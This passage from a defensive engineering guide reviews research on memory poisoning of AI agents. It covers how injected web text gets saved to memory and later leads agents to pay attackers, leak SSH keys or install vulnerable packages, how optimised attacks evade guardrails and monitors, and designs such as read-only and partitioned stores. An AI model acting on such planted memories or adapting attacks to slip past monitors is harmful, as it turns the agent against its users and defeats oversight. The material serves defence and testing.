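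Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. The researchers had picked attacks that had already worked, so the result confirms that real products are exposed but doesn't show how often a new attack would succeed.

Coding agents seem to protect their own instruction files better. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tried to use outside content to make Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex rewrite those files, and didn't easily succeed. They give no success rate for these early attempts. For their main experiments, they wrote the attack text into the files directly, so their results cover only what happens once it is there.

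### Getting it loaded

In XSPI-Bench, the incorporation rate was 100% for a store that the harness loaded in full every time and about 50% for stores that the agent had to search. In 79.4% of the incorporation failures, the agent never ran a search.

Searching a memory store for relevant entries may not keep a planted note out of unrelated tasks, so builders have to test with the retriever the agent will actually use. In *Hidden in Memory*, a separate model that chose which memories to load picked the false tool-action memory for 94–98% of related tasks and 13–18% of unrelated ones. A search that always returned the five memories closest in meaning to the request, out of 40 to 60, returned the false memory at least 98% of the time, even for unrelated tasks. That search has to return five results even when none are relevant, and an instruction about handling files closely resembles a request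 to handle files.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compares five memory systems: A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora. Its benchmark has 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, with each task in its own session. The researchers add the attack text to one tool result, usually in the first session, then let the agent keep working and updating its memory. The main experiments use GPT-5.6-Luna.

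Four of the systems stored some form of the text in at least 97% of runs within a single domain, but the share of later sessions that loaded it ranged from 33.4% with Graphiti to 89.8% with A-MEM. Graphiti records the whole session and answers searches with short facts extracted from it. In one banking run, it had stored the attack text word for word, but the facts it returned did not include it.

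The memory's initial contents also affect the result. When Yang and colleagues first filled memory with about 48 harmless conversations per run, later sessions loaded the attack text less often in all five systems. With Letta, the share of later sessions that loaded it fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and the share of later tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal fell from 14.3% to zero. A test that starts with an empty memory may therefore exaggerate the danger to an agent that has been running for a year, though it may be about right for a newly installed one. It makes sense to test with both empty and filled memory.

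### Getting the agent to act on it

In XSPI-Bench, attacks that planted a false fact succeeded end to end 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attacks on the agent's actions and 6.8% for attacks on its preferences. Xie and colleagues explain that a model readily treats a new fact as background, whereas a planted preference has to displace the criteria the model is already using. A false supplier account number planted in the purchasing agent's memory would be a false fact, the type of attack that succeeded most often.

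For the last column of the table above, Pulipaka and colleagues placed a paraphrase of each memory directly in the memory file of a simulated agent built with OpenClaw, then gave the agent a new task. They did this because Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved so few tool-action memories on its own that there would have been little to study. Sonnet acted on 60% of the memories it loaded during related tasks, so nearly all of its protection came from its low write rate.

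The researchers also combined the stages into end-to-end rates. On related tasks, these rates ranged across the six models from 3.0% to 66.0% for tool actions and from 41.0% to 73.9% for beliefs and preferences. On unrelated tasks, no rate exceeded 5%.

Gadgil and colleagues tested Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The planted instructions told the agent to write code that prints the user's private SSH key, to install a package version with known vulnerabilities, or to recommend a particular credit card. Each figure comes from ten trials.

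| Model | Print the private key | Install the vulnerable package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Each instruction was in a different file, so the columns don't show which goal is easiest in general. The planted instruction could also survive when the score was zero. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but it treated the instruction as legitimate. In one case it moved the instruction into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, and told the user to do the installation. Opus 4.7 refused to write the code that prints the key, but the instruction was still in the file at the end of every three-session run. A later session with a weaker model could then obey it. A test should therefore record what remains in the store as well as what the agent did.

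Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, call the same general pattern a Sleeper Attack. Their benchmark of 1,896 cases compares three kinds of attack: a dormant instruction, an instruction that makes the agent first ask the user for missing details, and a corrupted fact. They tested Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.5-Plus, Qwen3.5-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.4, using simulated tools.

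On average, injected instructions succeeded 8.8% of the time in a direct attack within one request, 32.4% when they lay dormant in memory, and 39.2% when they lay dormant in reusable skills. For corrupted facts, the corresponding rates were 14.1%, 40.7% and 58.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 6.2% under direct attack to 92.6% when the instruction came from a skill, so resistance to ordinary prompt injection is weak evidence of resistance to stored injection.

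The two requests in the main experiment belonged to the same session, so the earlier conversation was still available. Those figures therefore don't isolate memory, which the third step of the procedure requires. To isolate it, Li and colleagues ran a follow-up in which they took the attacks that had failed even though the agent had saved the text, and tried again in a fresh session. For dormant instructions in Qwen3.5-Plus's memory, the share of saved attacks that eventually succeeded rose from 41.0% to 85.6%. For Qwen3.5-Flash, it rose from 8.5% to 18.3%.

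The researchers also ran 150 tasks per model in OpenCode, a working agent framework, with real file, database and web operations. The attacks succeeded in 40.0% of tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

### What four detectors caught

Xie and colleagues tested whether four openly available guardrails, small models that flag dangerous text, would detect the attacks in XSPI-Bench. They ran the guardrails on both the first and second sessions, but in the second they counted only attacks that had been saved and loaded.

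| Guardrail | Detected in the first session | Detected in the second session |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 14.8% | 36.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Even the best guardrail missed nearly two-thirds of the attacks that had reached the second session. A builder who relies on a guardrail should include it in the test and measure how many attacks get past it.

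### Did the later session have more permissions?

All five benchmarks show that stored text can influence a later session, but none measures what changes when that session has a permission the first one lacked.

| Benchmark | Permissions of the two sessions |
|---|---|
| XSPI-Bench | The same 14 tools in each setting, with no difference described |
| *Hidden in Memory* | A chat that reads documents, then a separate agent with tools; the gap is incidental, and the researchers placed the memory by hand |
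| *MemoryDojo* | Some sequences share one memory across banking, Slack and other tasks, but the results aren't broken down by what the planting session could do |
| *Bad Memory* | The same workspace throughout, with the text already planted |
| Sleeper Attack | The design deliberately leaves out the access controls of individual services |

The results are still relevant because a model that loads a note about a bank account usually can't tell what the session that wrote it was allowed to do. There is little reason to expect the note to lose its influence because that session couldn't make payments. But a real low-trust session may have different instructions and fewer ways to write to memory, and a real payments session may require approval. The published rates show that each step of the attack can succeed, but not how likely a web page is to move money in a particular deployment.

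### Adding the missing condition

A builder can measure whether a planted note survives and affects a later session. In the purchasing case, the browsing session gets no payment tool, and the payments session gets one connected to a fake bank. Before starting, the tester should try to call the payment tool from the browsing session and confirm that the harness blocks the call. A prompt telling the browsing session not to make payments isn't enough, because the session would still have permission to make them.

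Four versions of the test separate the possible explanations for a bad payment:

| Version | Browsing session | Store | Later session | Meaning of a transfer to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Altered page, cannot pay | Kept | Can pay | The note has gained a permission |
| Clean page | Genuine page, cannot pay | Kept | Can pay | The test itself is faulty, or an old note remains |
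| Emptied store | Altered page, cannot pay | Emptied | Can pay | The text took a route missing from the inventory |
| Equal permissions | Altered page, can pay | Kept | Can pay | The attack works without any permission gap |

The first and last versions should be compared with each other. If the later session pays the attacker about equally often in both, then removing the payment tool from the browsing session has stopped immediate theft but has not reduced delayed theft. Payments made by the browsing session itself should be counted separately.

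If the path runs through a third session, such as the one that drafts the purchasing handbook, the test has to include that session. If a check outside the model can block a transfer, the tester should count the transfers the agent proposed as well as those that went through. Otherwise, when the check blocks a transfer, the results won't show that the note still influences the agent.

### Reading a zero

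Suppose the escalation test produces no bad payments. How reassuring this is depends on the number of trials. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

With no successes in 6 trials, the bound is about 39%, and with none in 60 it is about 5%. Each zero in *Bad Memory* comes from ten trials, which gives a bound of 26%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 trials with no successes.

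Each stage needs its own sample size. Suppose only six notes reach the payments session in 60 runs, and none causes a payment. The upper bound on the end-to-end rate is about 5%, but the upper bound on the activation rate is 39% because only six trials tested it. The activation bound becomes important if a new model or a looser saving policy lets more notes through.

The trials also have to be independent. Letta's zero in *MemoryDojo* comes from 31 task sequences, each run with four attack goals. Treating these as 124 independent trials gives an upper bound of 2.4%, but runs of the same sequence share their tasks and stored conversations. Counting each sequence once raises the bound to 9.2%. Similarly, running one prompt 60 times provides a lot of evidence about that prompt but little about others.

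Small samples are noisy even when the result isn't zero. Gadgil and colleagues tested Haiku 4.5 with the SSH key instruction once on its own and once as the start of a longer sequence. The first session was the same in both tests, but the success rates were 80% and 60%.

A bound of 5% per attempt may still be too high. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts at that rate would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

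### Attackers who adapt

The bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. A real attacker who fails will change the wording, and may know how the defence works.

Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated prompt optimiser to write instructions that told the assistant not to save memories from outside content. With these instructions, Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2% of the false beliefs and preferences, down from 95.0%. The researchers then repeated their search for attack text with the defence switched on. In each round, Kimi K2.5 proposed a wording, a stand-in for the target assistant tried it, and Kimi K2.5 explained any failures. The new text raised the write rate to 64.6%, so the first test alone would have overstated how well the defence worked.

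Adapting the attack didn't always help the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved nothing under the same defence with either version. Under a different defence, which wrapped outside content in warning tags, the adapted attack did worse than the original on DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 67.4% against 78.8%. A tester should run both versions and judge the defence by whichever attack does better.

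An attacker can also adapt to the memory system. Yang and colleagues gave an optimising model a description of each system and a set of practice tasks that were not in the benchmark. The table shows the effect on GPT-5.6-Luna when all the tasks came from one domain.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected: original text | Later tasks affected: optimised text | Runs affected at least once: original text | Runs affected at least once: optimised text |
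|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

Letta looked safer than A-MEM on both measures with the original text, but it had the highest share of affected tasks with the optimised text. Most of that change came from the last stage. Among sessions that loaded the text, the share that achieved the attacker's goal rose from 23.6% to 64.1%. The optimised text also worked on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and GLM-5.3-Flash, at widely varying rates.

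Some published defences have not been tested against attackers who adapt to them. Li and colleagues found that a monitor that inspects tool results and proposed memory writes cut average attack success from 31.8% to 16.4% across four models. They used fixed attack templates, so an attacker who had studied the monitor might succeed more often.

To include such an attacker, a builder can give an optimising model the full text of the defence and a fixed number of attempts. The model should develop its attacks on one set of pages and requests, and the tester should score the best attack on another set. Keeping the defence's prompt secret is a poor substitute for this test, since Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed several vendors' system prompts largely from public leaks.

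## Making memory read-only for sessions that read untrusted content

The attacker's account number reaches the payments session because the browsing session can save it to the notes. With read-only access to the notes, the browsing session can't put the number there. This is Biba's rule against writing up, and some agent products offer read-only access as a setting. The setting has to be applied to the browsing session, but a builder can easily apply it to the wrong session.

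### Which session to restrict

The browsing session should have read-only access to memory because it reads untrusted content and could otherwise save an attacker's account number to the notes. Restricting the payments session instead, because it can move money, would only stop that session from changing the notes. It could still load the account number that the browsing session saved.

| Browsing session's access to the notes | Payments session's access to the notes | Can the browsing session pass web text to the payments session through the notes? |
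|---|---|---|
| Read and write | Read and write | Yes |
| Read and write | Read only | Yes |
| Read only | Read and write | No |
| Read only | Read only | No |

Read-only access is less useful for the payments session, but it helps if that session opens an emailed invoice. The invoice is untrusted content, and read-only access stops the session from saving any of it to memory for later sessions.

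The restriction has to cover every store that feeds the payments session, even indirectly. In the earlier example, Browsing writes to Notes, Drafting turns Notes into Procedures, and Payments loads Procedures. Making Procedures read-only for Browsing changes nothing, because Browsing doesn't write to it. The builder has to remove Browsing's write access to Notes or stop Drafting from turning Notes into Procedures.

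### The setting in Managed Agents

In Claude Managed Agents, a memory store appears to the agent as a directory of text files. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory* (as of November 2026), a developer can attach up to eight stores to a session and set each one to `read_write`, the default, or `read_only`. The same store can therefore be read-only in a browsing session and writable in a session that reads no outside content.

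A developer who keeps the default lets sessions that read untrusted content write to memory. In the June 2026 version of the page, Anthropic warned that a prompt injection in a web page, a user's prompt or a tool's output could write harmful text to the store, and that later sessions would trust that text. It recommended `read_only` for any store the agent doesn't need to modify. dsebastien recorded the same warning in October in *Claude Managed Agents Memory Stores*.

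The file system enforces the read-only setting, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A read-only directory should reject writes from code the agent runs as well as from its file-editing tool. A developer can also attach up to 4,096 characters of instructions to a memory store, but an instruction there not to save web content works only if the model follows it.

Developers attach memory stores when they create a session and can't add or remove one while it runs. If a session starts with a writable store and opens a web page an hour later, the store stays attached. It is therefore safer to set access based on what untrusted content the session's tools could bring in, rather than on what its task seems to need.

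The read-only setting also applies only to the directory. Developers can edit memories through Anthropic's API, so an agent that got hold of an API key might change a store that is read-only in its session. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, a guide to running an agent's tools on your own machines, recommends keeping the key off those machines because the agent's tool calls could read it.

On self-hosted machines, the agent works on a copy of the store, and a program called the worker syncs the copy with the original. A builder can test the read-only setting there by trying to write from the browsing session, ending the session, and then reading the store through the API to see whether the change reached the original.

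### Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code has two kinds of memory, according to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation. People write instructions in CLAUDE.md files, and Claude writes notes for itself in auto memory. Auto memory is on by default in local sessions, and every conversation loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the auto memory index file, MEMORY.md. All copies of a repository on one machine normally share these notes, so a session that reads web pages will share memory with one that deploys code if both work on the same repository.

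A developer can turn auto memory off for the web-reading session by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_AUTO_MEMORY=1`. This doesn't make the memory files read-only, so a session that can run shell commands may still be able to edit them. The agent can also edit CLAUDE.md when someone asks it to. Anthropic describes both auto memory and CLAUDE.md as context, not enforced configuration. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that runs automatically at a fixed point in a session.

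Codex has separate settings for writing and reading memory. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, `generate_memories` controls whether new threads can contribute to memory, and `use_memories` controls whether later sessions load it. For a thread that browses, `generate_memories` should be off. Memory is off entirely until the user enables it.

Another Codex setting, `disable_on_external_context`, nearly automates the rule. When it is on, Codex excludes from memory any thread that used external context such as web search or MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to outside tools. The sample configuration in *Codex CLI Memories* (Vaughan, 2026) sets it to `false`, which suggests that users have to turn it on themselves. OpenAI's examples of external context don't include files in a cloned repository, so a builder should test whether a thread that read a malicious README stays out of memory.

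### What read-only access leaves open

Making a store read-only preserves whatever is already in it. If the notes contain the attacker's account number, the browsing session can no longer correct it. Claude Code routinely deletes old transcripts but not memory files, which remain until the user or Claude edits or deletes them. When a Managed Agents store has outgrown its purpose, Anthropic suggests attaching it read-only beside a new one, which would keep any poisoned note in use. An operator should therefore check a store's contents before making it read-only, or start an empty store and add only checked notes.

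Other programs may also write to memory, as an approved software installation did in the MemoryTrap attack on Claude Code. The version Cisco examined loaded the first 200 lines of MEMORY.md directly into the system prompt, so changing that file was enough to affect later sessions. OWASP reports that the attacker's payload also reached the global hooks configuration. A malicious hook could rewrite a memory file at the start of every session without the model saving anything.

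OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes background agents that turn captures of the user's screen into Codex memories. A web page open in the user's own browser could therefore reach memory even if no Codex thread visited it. The user can pause Chronicle or turn it off.

Background jobs that reorganise memory can also bring untrusted content into it. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job for Managed Agents that reads a memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and new insights added. If the transcripts include a browsing session, the supplier's page can influence the new store even though that session had no write access to the old one. The developer chooses the sessions by ID and can leave out browsing sessions. Telling the model to ignore web content would be a weaker protection, because it depends on the model following the instruction.

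Ordinary files can carry the same text. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a lead agent that delegates parts of a job to specialist agents, which each have their own tools but share a filesystem. A specialist that browses the web could write a file that another specialist, one able to deploy code, later reads, without either using a memory store.

Codex workspaces have a similar gap. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a profile based on the built-in `:workspace` keeps the `.codex` directory read-only unless the user overrides this, but the rest of the workspace can be writable. That could include AGENTS.md, where GPT-5.2 moved a planted instruction in *Bad Memory*. Files like this should also be read-only for the browsing session.

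### What the agent stops learning

A purchasing agent learns much of its job while browsing, such as which suppliers quote prices without tax, which product pages are out of date and which file formats it can't open. With read-only memory, it has to rediscover these things in every session. It also can't save trustworthy corrections from its own user, such as when an employee tells it during a browsing session that the company no longer buys from a certain supplier.

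Before OpenClaw summarises a long conversation, it silently reminds the model to save lasting notes. According to OpenClaw, read-only sandboxes skip this step. That closes one automatic route from untrusted content into memory, but the agent may lose details that the summary leaves out.

Customers of Managed Agents have reported large gains from memory. Rakuten told Anthropic that its agents made 97% fewer first-pass errors, at 27% lower cost and with 34% less delay. In tests at the legal AI company Harvey, completion rates rose about sixfold with dreaming, as the agents remembered workarounds for file types and tools. These are customers' own results in a vendor's announcements, and they don't show how much of the gain came from sessions that read untrusted content. But a builder who turns off memory writes for all such sessions could lose a lot of that benefit.

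### Letting notes wait for review

A middle course is to let the browsing session write notes that no privileged session can load until someone approves them. In Managed Agents, a builder can set this up with two stores:

| Session or person | Approved notes | Waiting notes |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing session | Read only | Read and write |
| Payments session | Read only | Not attached |
| Reviewer, through the API | Read and write | Read |

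The browsing session can use its own notes straight away, including any that an attacker planted, but it can't pay anyone. The payments session can read a note only after the reviewer copies it into the approved store. That approval is an endorsement, a deliberate decision by an authorised party to raise the trust level of a specific piece of content.

The reviewer should copy the exact text they read, because the browsing session may have changed the waiting note since then. If the new note replaces an old one, the API can apply the update only if the old note hasn't changed since the reviewer checked it.

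The payments session must not review the waiting notes itself, because it would have to load them. A separate model could do a first review, but it would be reading untrusted content, so a prompt injection might cause it to approve a note. Its session should have no permission to make payments, and its decision shouldn't be final for notes that could affect a payment.

Dreams can work the same way. The job leaves the original store untouched, so a developer can inspect the new store before attaching or discarding it. Anthropic also lets dreaming update memory automatically, which skips the review. Because a dream can reorganise the whole store, the reviewer may have to compare two complete stores instead of reading a few new notes.

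### Automatic review of each write

Reviewing every note by hand takes time, so a builder may want software to do most of it. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) describes DASGuard, a defence that checks file changes and other actions before they take effect. DASGuard follows an agent's whole sequence of steps, because an attacker can split an attack into steps that each look harmless.

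For a file change, DASGuard works as follows:

1. It applies the change to a shadow copy of the file.
2. It scans the changed passages for text that could steer the agent later, such as a command or a new rule. It uses fixed rules, similarity to known examples and matches with passages it has already flagged.
3. It traces each suspect passage to its source and checks whether the user or developer clearly authorised it.
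4. It saves the change as written, saves a cleaned version or blocks it.

Cleaning can mean deleting an instruction, quoting a claim as data or marking it as unverified. DASGuard blocks unauthorised external actions, such as sending a message, because nobody can repair them afterwards.

Tan and colleagues define the last intervention point as the first step after which nobody can prevent the attack. In the purchasing case, that step is the transfer to the attacker. Blocking the transfer saves the money but leaves the note for another session to load. Tan and colleagues therefore count a defence as successful only if it also keeps unsafe text from being saved for later use.

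DASGuard was tested on ClawTrojan, a benchmark with 339 attacks and 23 clean or borderline tasks in a simulated OpenClaw workspace. The table compares DASGuard with no defence and with the next best defence tested, an adaptation of CaMeL, which restricts how data can flow between tools. All three rows use GPT-5.4.

| Defence | Malicious steps that succeeded | Attacks in which every malicious step succeeded | False positives on clean steps |
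|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 89.1% | 1.1% |
| CaMeL | 74.3% | 52.5% | 5.4% |
| DASGuard | 15.8% | 5.9% | 13.0% |

Tan and colleagues don't report a separate blocking rate, and subtracting 15.8% from 100% doesn't give one. The remainder includes partial successes, in which the defence stopped the main harm but left unsafe text that could still affect a later session. The 5.9% figure counts only attacks in which every malicious step succeeded, so it can exclude attacks that did some harm.

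DASGuard did worst at stopping the agent from falsifying documents that later tasks might trust. In this category, which is the closest to putting a false bank account in a supplier note, 29.0% of malicious steps succeeded.

The researchers tested the benchmark's attacks on GPT-5.4 and repaired those that failed, which partly explains the 95.5% success rate without a defence. The figure therefore doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed in ordinary use. The researchers also haven't tested DASGuard against attackers who adapt to it.

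DASGuard's false-positive rate comes from only 92 clean steps, 12 of which it wrongly flagged. Even if those steps were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 21%. Tan and colleagues suggest sending false blocks to the user and expect this to be a small burden, but the burden depends on how many notes the agent writes. Suppose it saves 1,000 notes, five of them poisoned, and a filter with a 13% false-positive rate catches all five. The filter would also flag about 129 harmless notes, so about one in every 27 notes the user reviewed would be poisoned.

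### What a reviewer can see in a harmless-looking note

A reviewer can spot a note that tells the agent to ignore its instructions or send data to a strange address, but will probably miss a false change of bank details that looks genuine.

A reviewer who reads notes one at a time can also miss what they do together. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a project note has an instruction to include a short diagnostic section in release reports. Later, a configuration file defines that section as text copied from a file of private notes. When the user asks for a release report, the agent may copy the private text into a shared document. A reviewer could reasonably approve the project note without seeing the configuration file, which might not exist yet.

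Knowing the source of a note helps more than reading it closely. When Tan and colleagues removed the source labels from DASGuard, 92.7% of malicious steps succeeded, almost as many as with no defence, even though DASGuard could still scan the text for suspicious passages. A person who sees only the text of a note has much the same problem.

The review screen should therefore show the note beside any older version it would replace, along with the session that wrote it and the pages that session had read. In Managed Agents, the audit log records which agent and session wrote each memory, and the session's record of tool calls can help the reviewer find the page. But if an attacker altered the supplier's page, the note will still match it, so the reviewer should call the supplier on a phone number the company already had before approving a new bank account.

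## Giving sessions of different trust separate memory

Giving the browsing session read-only memory also prevents it from taking notes. With separate stores, it can keep notes that the payments session never loads, which follows Biba's rule against reading less trusted data. How much protection separate stores give depends on where the builder draws the boundary between them.

### Choosing a boundary

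| Boundary | What it keeps apart | Can browsing notes still reach a payments session? |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Every session's notes | No, but no useful notes carry over either |
| Task | Notes from different jobs | Yes, if one job includes both browsing and paying |
| User | Different people's notes | Yes, if the same person starts both sessions |
| Project | Different projects' notes | Yes, if one project needs both sessions |
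| Trust level or permission | Notes from sessions with different exposure or powers | No, unless another channel connects them |

Dividing memory by user protects people from each other. *AIM* (2026), a memory framework for several users and agents, enforces this division in the search index, so one user's search can't return another's private memories. But on *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark of 91 long episodes in which several people share an agent, memory systems struggled to be useful, enforce access limits and carry out deletion requests all at once. Even a perfect division by user leaves a path from low-trust sessions to privileged ones within one person's memory. If an employee compares suppliers in March and pays an invoice in April, both sessions use that employee's store.

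Dividing memory by project leaves the same gap. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes project workspaces that hold task specifications and generated code but never transcripts. Owners and stewards can change the shared workspace, but viewers can't. Leaving out transcripts removes a lot of raw web text, but an agent could still copy a sentence from a web page into a task specification.

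Anthropic suggests one store per user, team or project for Managed Agents. A builder who follows this advice should split each store in two, one for sessions that read untrusted content and one for sessions that don't. Fifty employees with one store each would then need 100, though each session would attach only the few it uses.

Sessions can't always be ranked by trust. If one session can send email, another can deploy code, and both read web pages, neither ranks above the other. Comparing permissions gives a more precise rule. *P*(*s*) is the set of permissions that session *s* has, including its access to private data. If an exposed session *s* can write to a store, another session *t* may load from that store only if *P*(*t*) ⊆ *P*(*s*), meaning that *t* has no permission that *s* lacks. The email and deployment sessions each have a permission the other lacks, so they need separate stores.

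If every exposed writer and every reader pass the test, permissions can't grow along a chain of sessions, so an attacker who influences the first session gains no permissions through memory. The rule doesn't protect a session that both reads web pages and makes payments, because a malicious page can get that session to pay an attacker without using memory.

The harness must load a separate memory store for each trust level, and headings inside one shared file don't achieve that. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) put a harmless writing convention in an OpenClaw agent's memory, and the agent followed it in 14 of 30 office tasks. When they added a policy against unrequested additions to that memory, the agent still followed the convention in 4 of 30.

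### Removing the link in the two-hop path

In the earlier handbook example, Browsing and Payments already use different stores, but Drafting connects them by loading Notes and writing Procedures.

The builder could simply stop Drafting from loading Notes, but then nobody would turn the browsing notes into a handbook. Splitting Drafting in two keeps both jobs:

| Session | Loads from | Writes to | Exposed to web text? |
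|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | Web notes, Web handbook | Web notes | Yes |
| Web drafting | Web notes | Web handbook | Yes |
| Payment drafting | Documents by finance staff | Payment procedures | No |
| Payments | Payment procedures | Payment records | No |

To check the new design, the builder repeats the marking procedure from the inventory. The marks spread from Browsing to Web notes, Web drafting and Web handbook, then return to Browsing and stop. No marked store feeds Payment drafting or Payments, so no chain remains among the listed stores. Payment procedures should start from staff documents, because a copy of the old Procedures could include the attacker's account number.

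Payments shouldn't save receipts to Web notes either, because a prompt injection in Browsing could make the agent send them to an attacker. Saving them there wouldn't create an escalation path, since no privileged session would load them.

### When a session changes trust midway

A builder can't always sort sessions by trust in advance. Suppose a session loads private finance notes, has write access to the trusted store, and then opens a supplier's page to check a delivery date. After that, anything the session writes may carry text from the page, and the low-water-mark rule that Hu and colleagues adopt would treat those writes as untrusted. The harness should remove the session's write access to the trusted store before the page enters its context.

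Deleting the page from the context doesn't make the session trustworthy again, because the model may have repeated the page's text in its own replies. A summary of the whole session is untrusted for the same reason. If finance staff told the agent something worth keeping, the agent should save it before opening the page.

Removing write access protects later sessions but not the current one. The page could immediately influence a payment if the session can make one, and a prompt injection could also leak the finance notes. Splitting the session deals with both problems. The trusted session keeps its notes and permissions and never sees the page, while a separate session without those notes or permissions reads it. In Managed Agents, stores stay attached until the session ends, so a builder has to use separate sessions for any job that needs to write trusted notes and then browse.

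This session-wide rule is coarse, since one web excerpt makes even the user's stated preferences untrusted. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security layer between agents and their models, tools and storage that would instead label each memory according to the parts of the conversation that support it. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could blur the boundaries between those parts, so that a memory receives a more trusted label than it should. The session-wide rule is therefore safer for a memory store used in making payments.

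### Systems that separate memory

Evidence on these designs is limited. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on the security of agents and related systems and found the research weak on protecting persistent memory from corruption.

AgentKernel makes each agent's memory private by default. Another agent can read a memory only if its owner lists that agent, places the memory in a workspace for a shared task, or gets a person to approve its export. However, if a company used one agent for both browsing and payments, both tasks would share the same private memory, so the company would need either two agents or AgentKernel's trust labels as well. The separation also fails if an agent can reach the storage directly, for example with an old database password. Zou, Guo and colleagues report no experiments.

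Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, did test their system, though not against attacks. It keeps private fragments for each user and shared fragments that others may read. Each fragment *m* records the set of agents that contributed to it, *A*(*m*), and the set of resources they used, *R*(*m*), such as databases and tools. An agent *a* working for user *u* may read a shared fragment only if:

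*A*(*m*) ⊆ *A*(*u*) and *R*(*m*) ⊆ *R*(*a*)

Here *A*(*u*) is the set of agents the user may call, and *R*(*a*) is the set of resources the agent may use. The rule stops an agent from learning through memory what it couldn't have looked up itself. That protects secrets, but it can leave an escalation path open. If the payments agent can use both the web and the bank, it may read a fragment that a browsing agent made with the web alone. The permission rule above reverses the condition and would block that read. A payments agent with access only to the bank couldn't read the fragment under either rule.

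The tests measured accuracy and the number of calls to outside resources in three settings: full sharing, unequal access, and access that changed over time. In the third, users reached only the agents and resources that their permissions allowed. None of the tests included planted malicious text, so the results don't show how the system handles poisoning.

ZoneClaw comes closest to a division by trust. It splits OpenClaw's memory into a fixed policy, trusted memory and untrusted observations, and splits the agent into four roles:

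| Role | Job | Loads | Writes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Breaks up the user's request | Policy, trusted memory | Nothing |
| Observer | Reads outside content | Trusted tool notes, observations | Observations |
| Gatekeeper | Decides which observations to trust | All three | Trusted memory |
| Executor | Carries out the task | Policy, trusted memory | Nothing |

If the Executor needs a claim from an outside source recorded during a task, it calls the Observer, which saves the claim as an observation and doesn't return the text.

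Ma and colleagues tested attacks planted in emails, chat posts, forum posts and shop listings. After the first task, they started a new session that kept only the saved memory files. Across four models, the attacker succeeded in 372 of 480 trials without a defence and in 6 of 480 with ZoneClaw. The agents still completed 458 of the users' tasks with ZoneClaw in place. All six successful attacks were on GLM-5.2 or Qwen3.7-Plus, and none were on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5.

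These strong results depend on a model's judgement. The Gatekeeper reads untrusted observations and writes trusted memory, so it and everything downstream of it would count as exposed under the inventory rules. The Gatekeeper compares each claim with the policy and trusted memory before promoting it. Without that comparison, attackers' claims entered trusted memory in 46 of 60 trials.

Two other attacks designed to get past the Gatekeeper also failed in all 15 trials of each. One planted evidence of approval, and the other split an instruction into harmless-looking pieces. Even if all 30 trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 10%. ZoneClaw enforces its roles by limiting which files each one receives and by using hooks in the harness, not through the operating system. A builder could strengthen the boundary by replacing the Gatekeeper with a human reviewer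 and enforcing file access in the storage system.

### Ways around a partition

Sessions with separate memory stores often still share other places where text can persist. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which some agents passed harmful goals to later agents through shared files after researchers turned off the memory tool. Those goals came from the agents' system prompts, but planted web text could be passed through the same files. Shared skills also need to be separated, because Li and colleagues found that planted text worked even better in skills than in ordinary memory.

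A code repository can reconnect sessions in the same way. If the browsing session commits a file, a deployment session may load that file the next time it updates its copy of the repository. The browsing session can have its own branch, as long as someone reviews its changes before merging them into a branch the deployment session uses.

Mailboxes can also carry data between sessions, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the browsing session emails its supplier comparison to an employee, and the payments session later searches that employee's mailbox for the invoice. The payments session may find the attacker's account number in an internal email, where it looks more trustworthy than it did on the web page.

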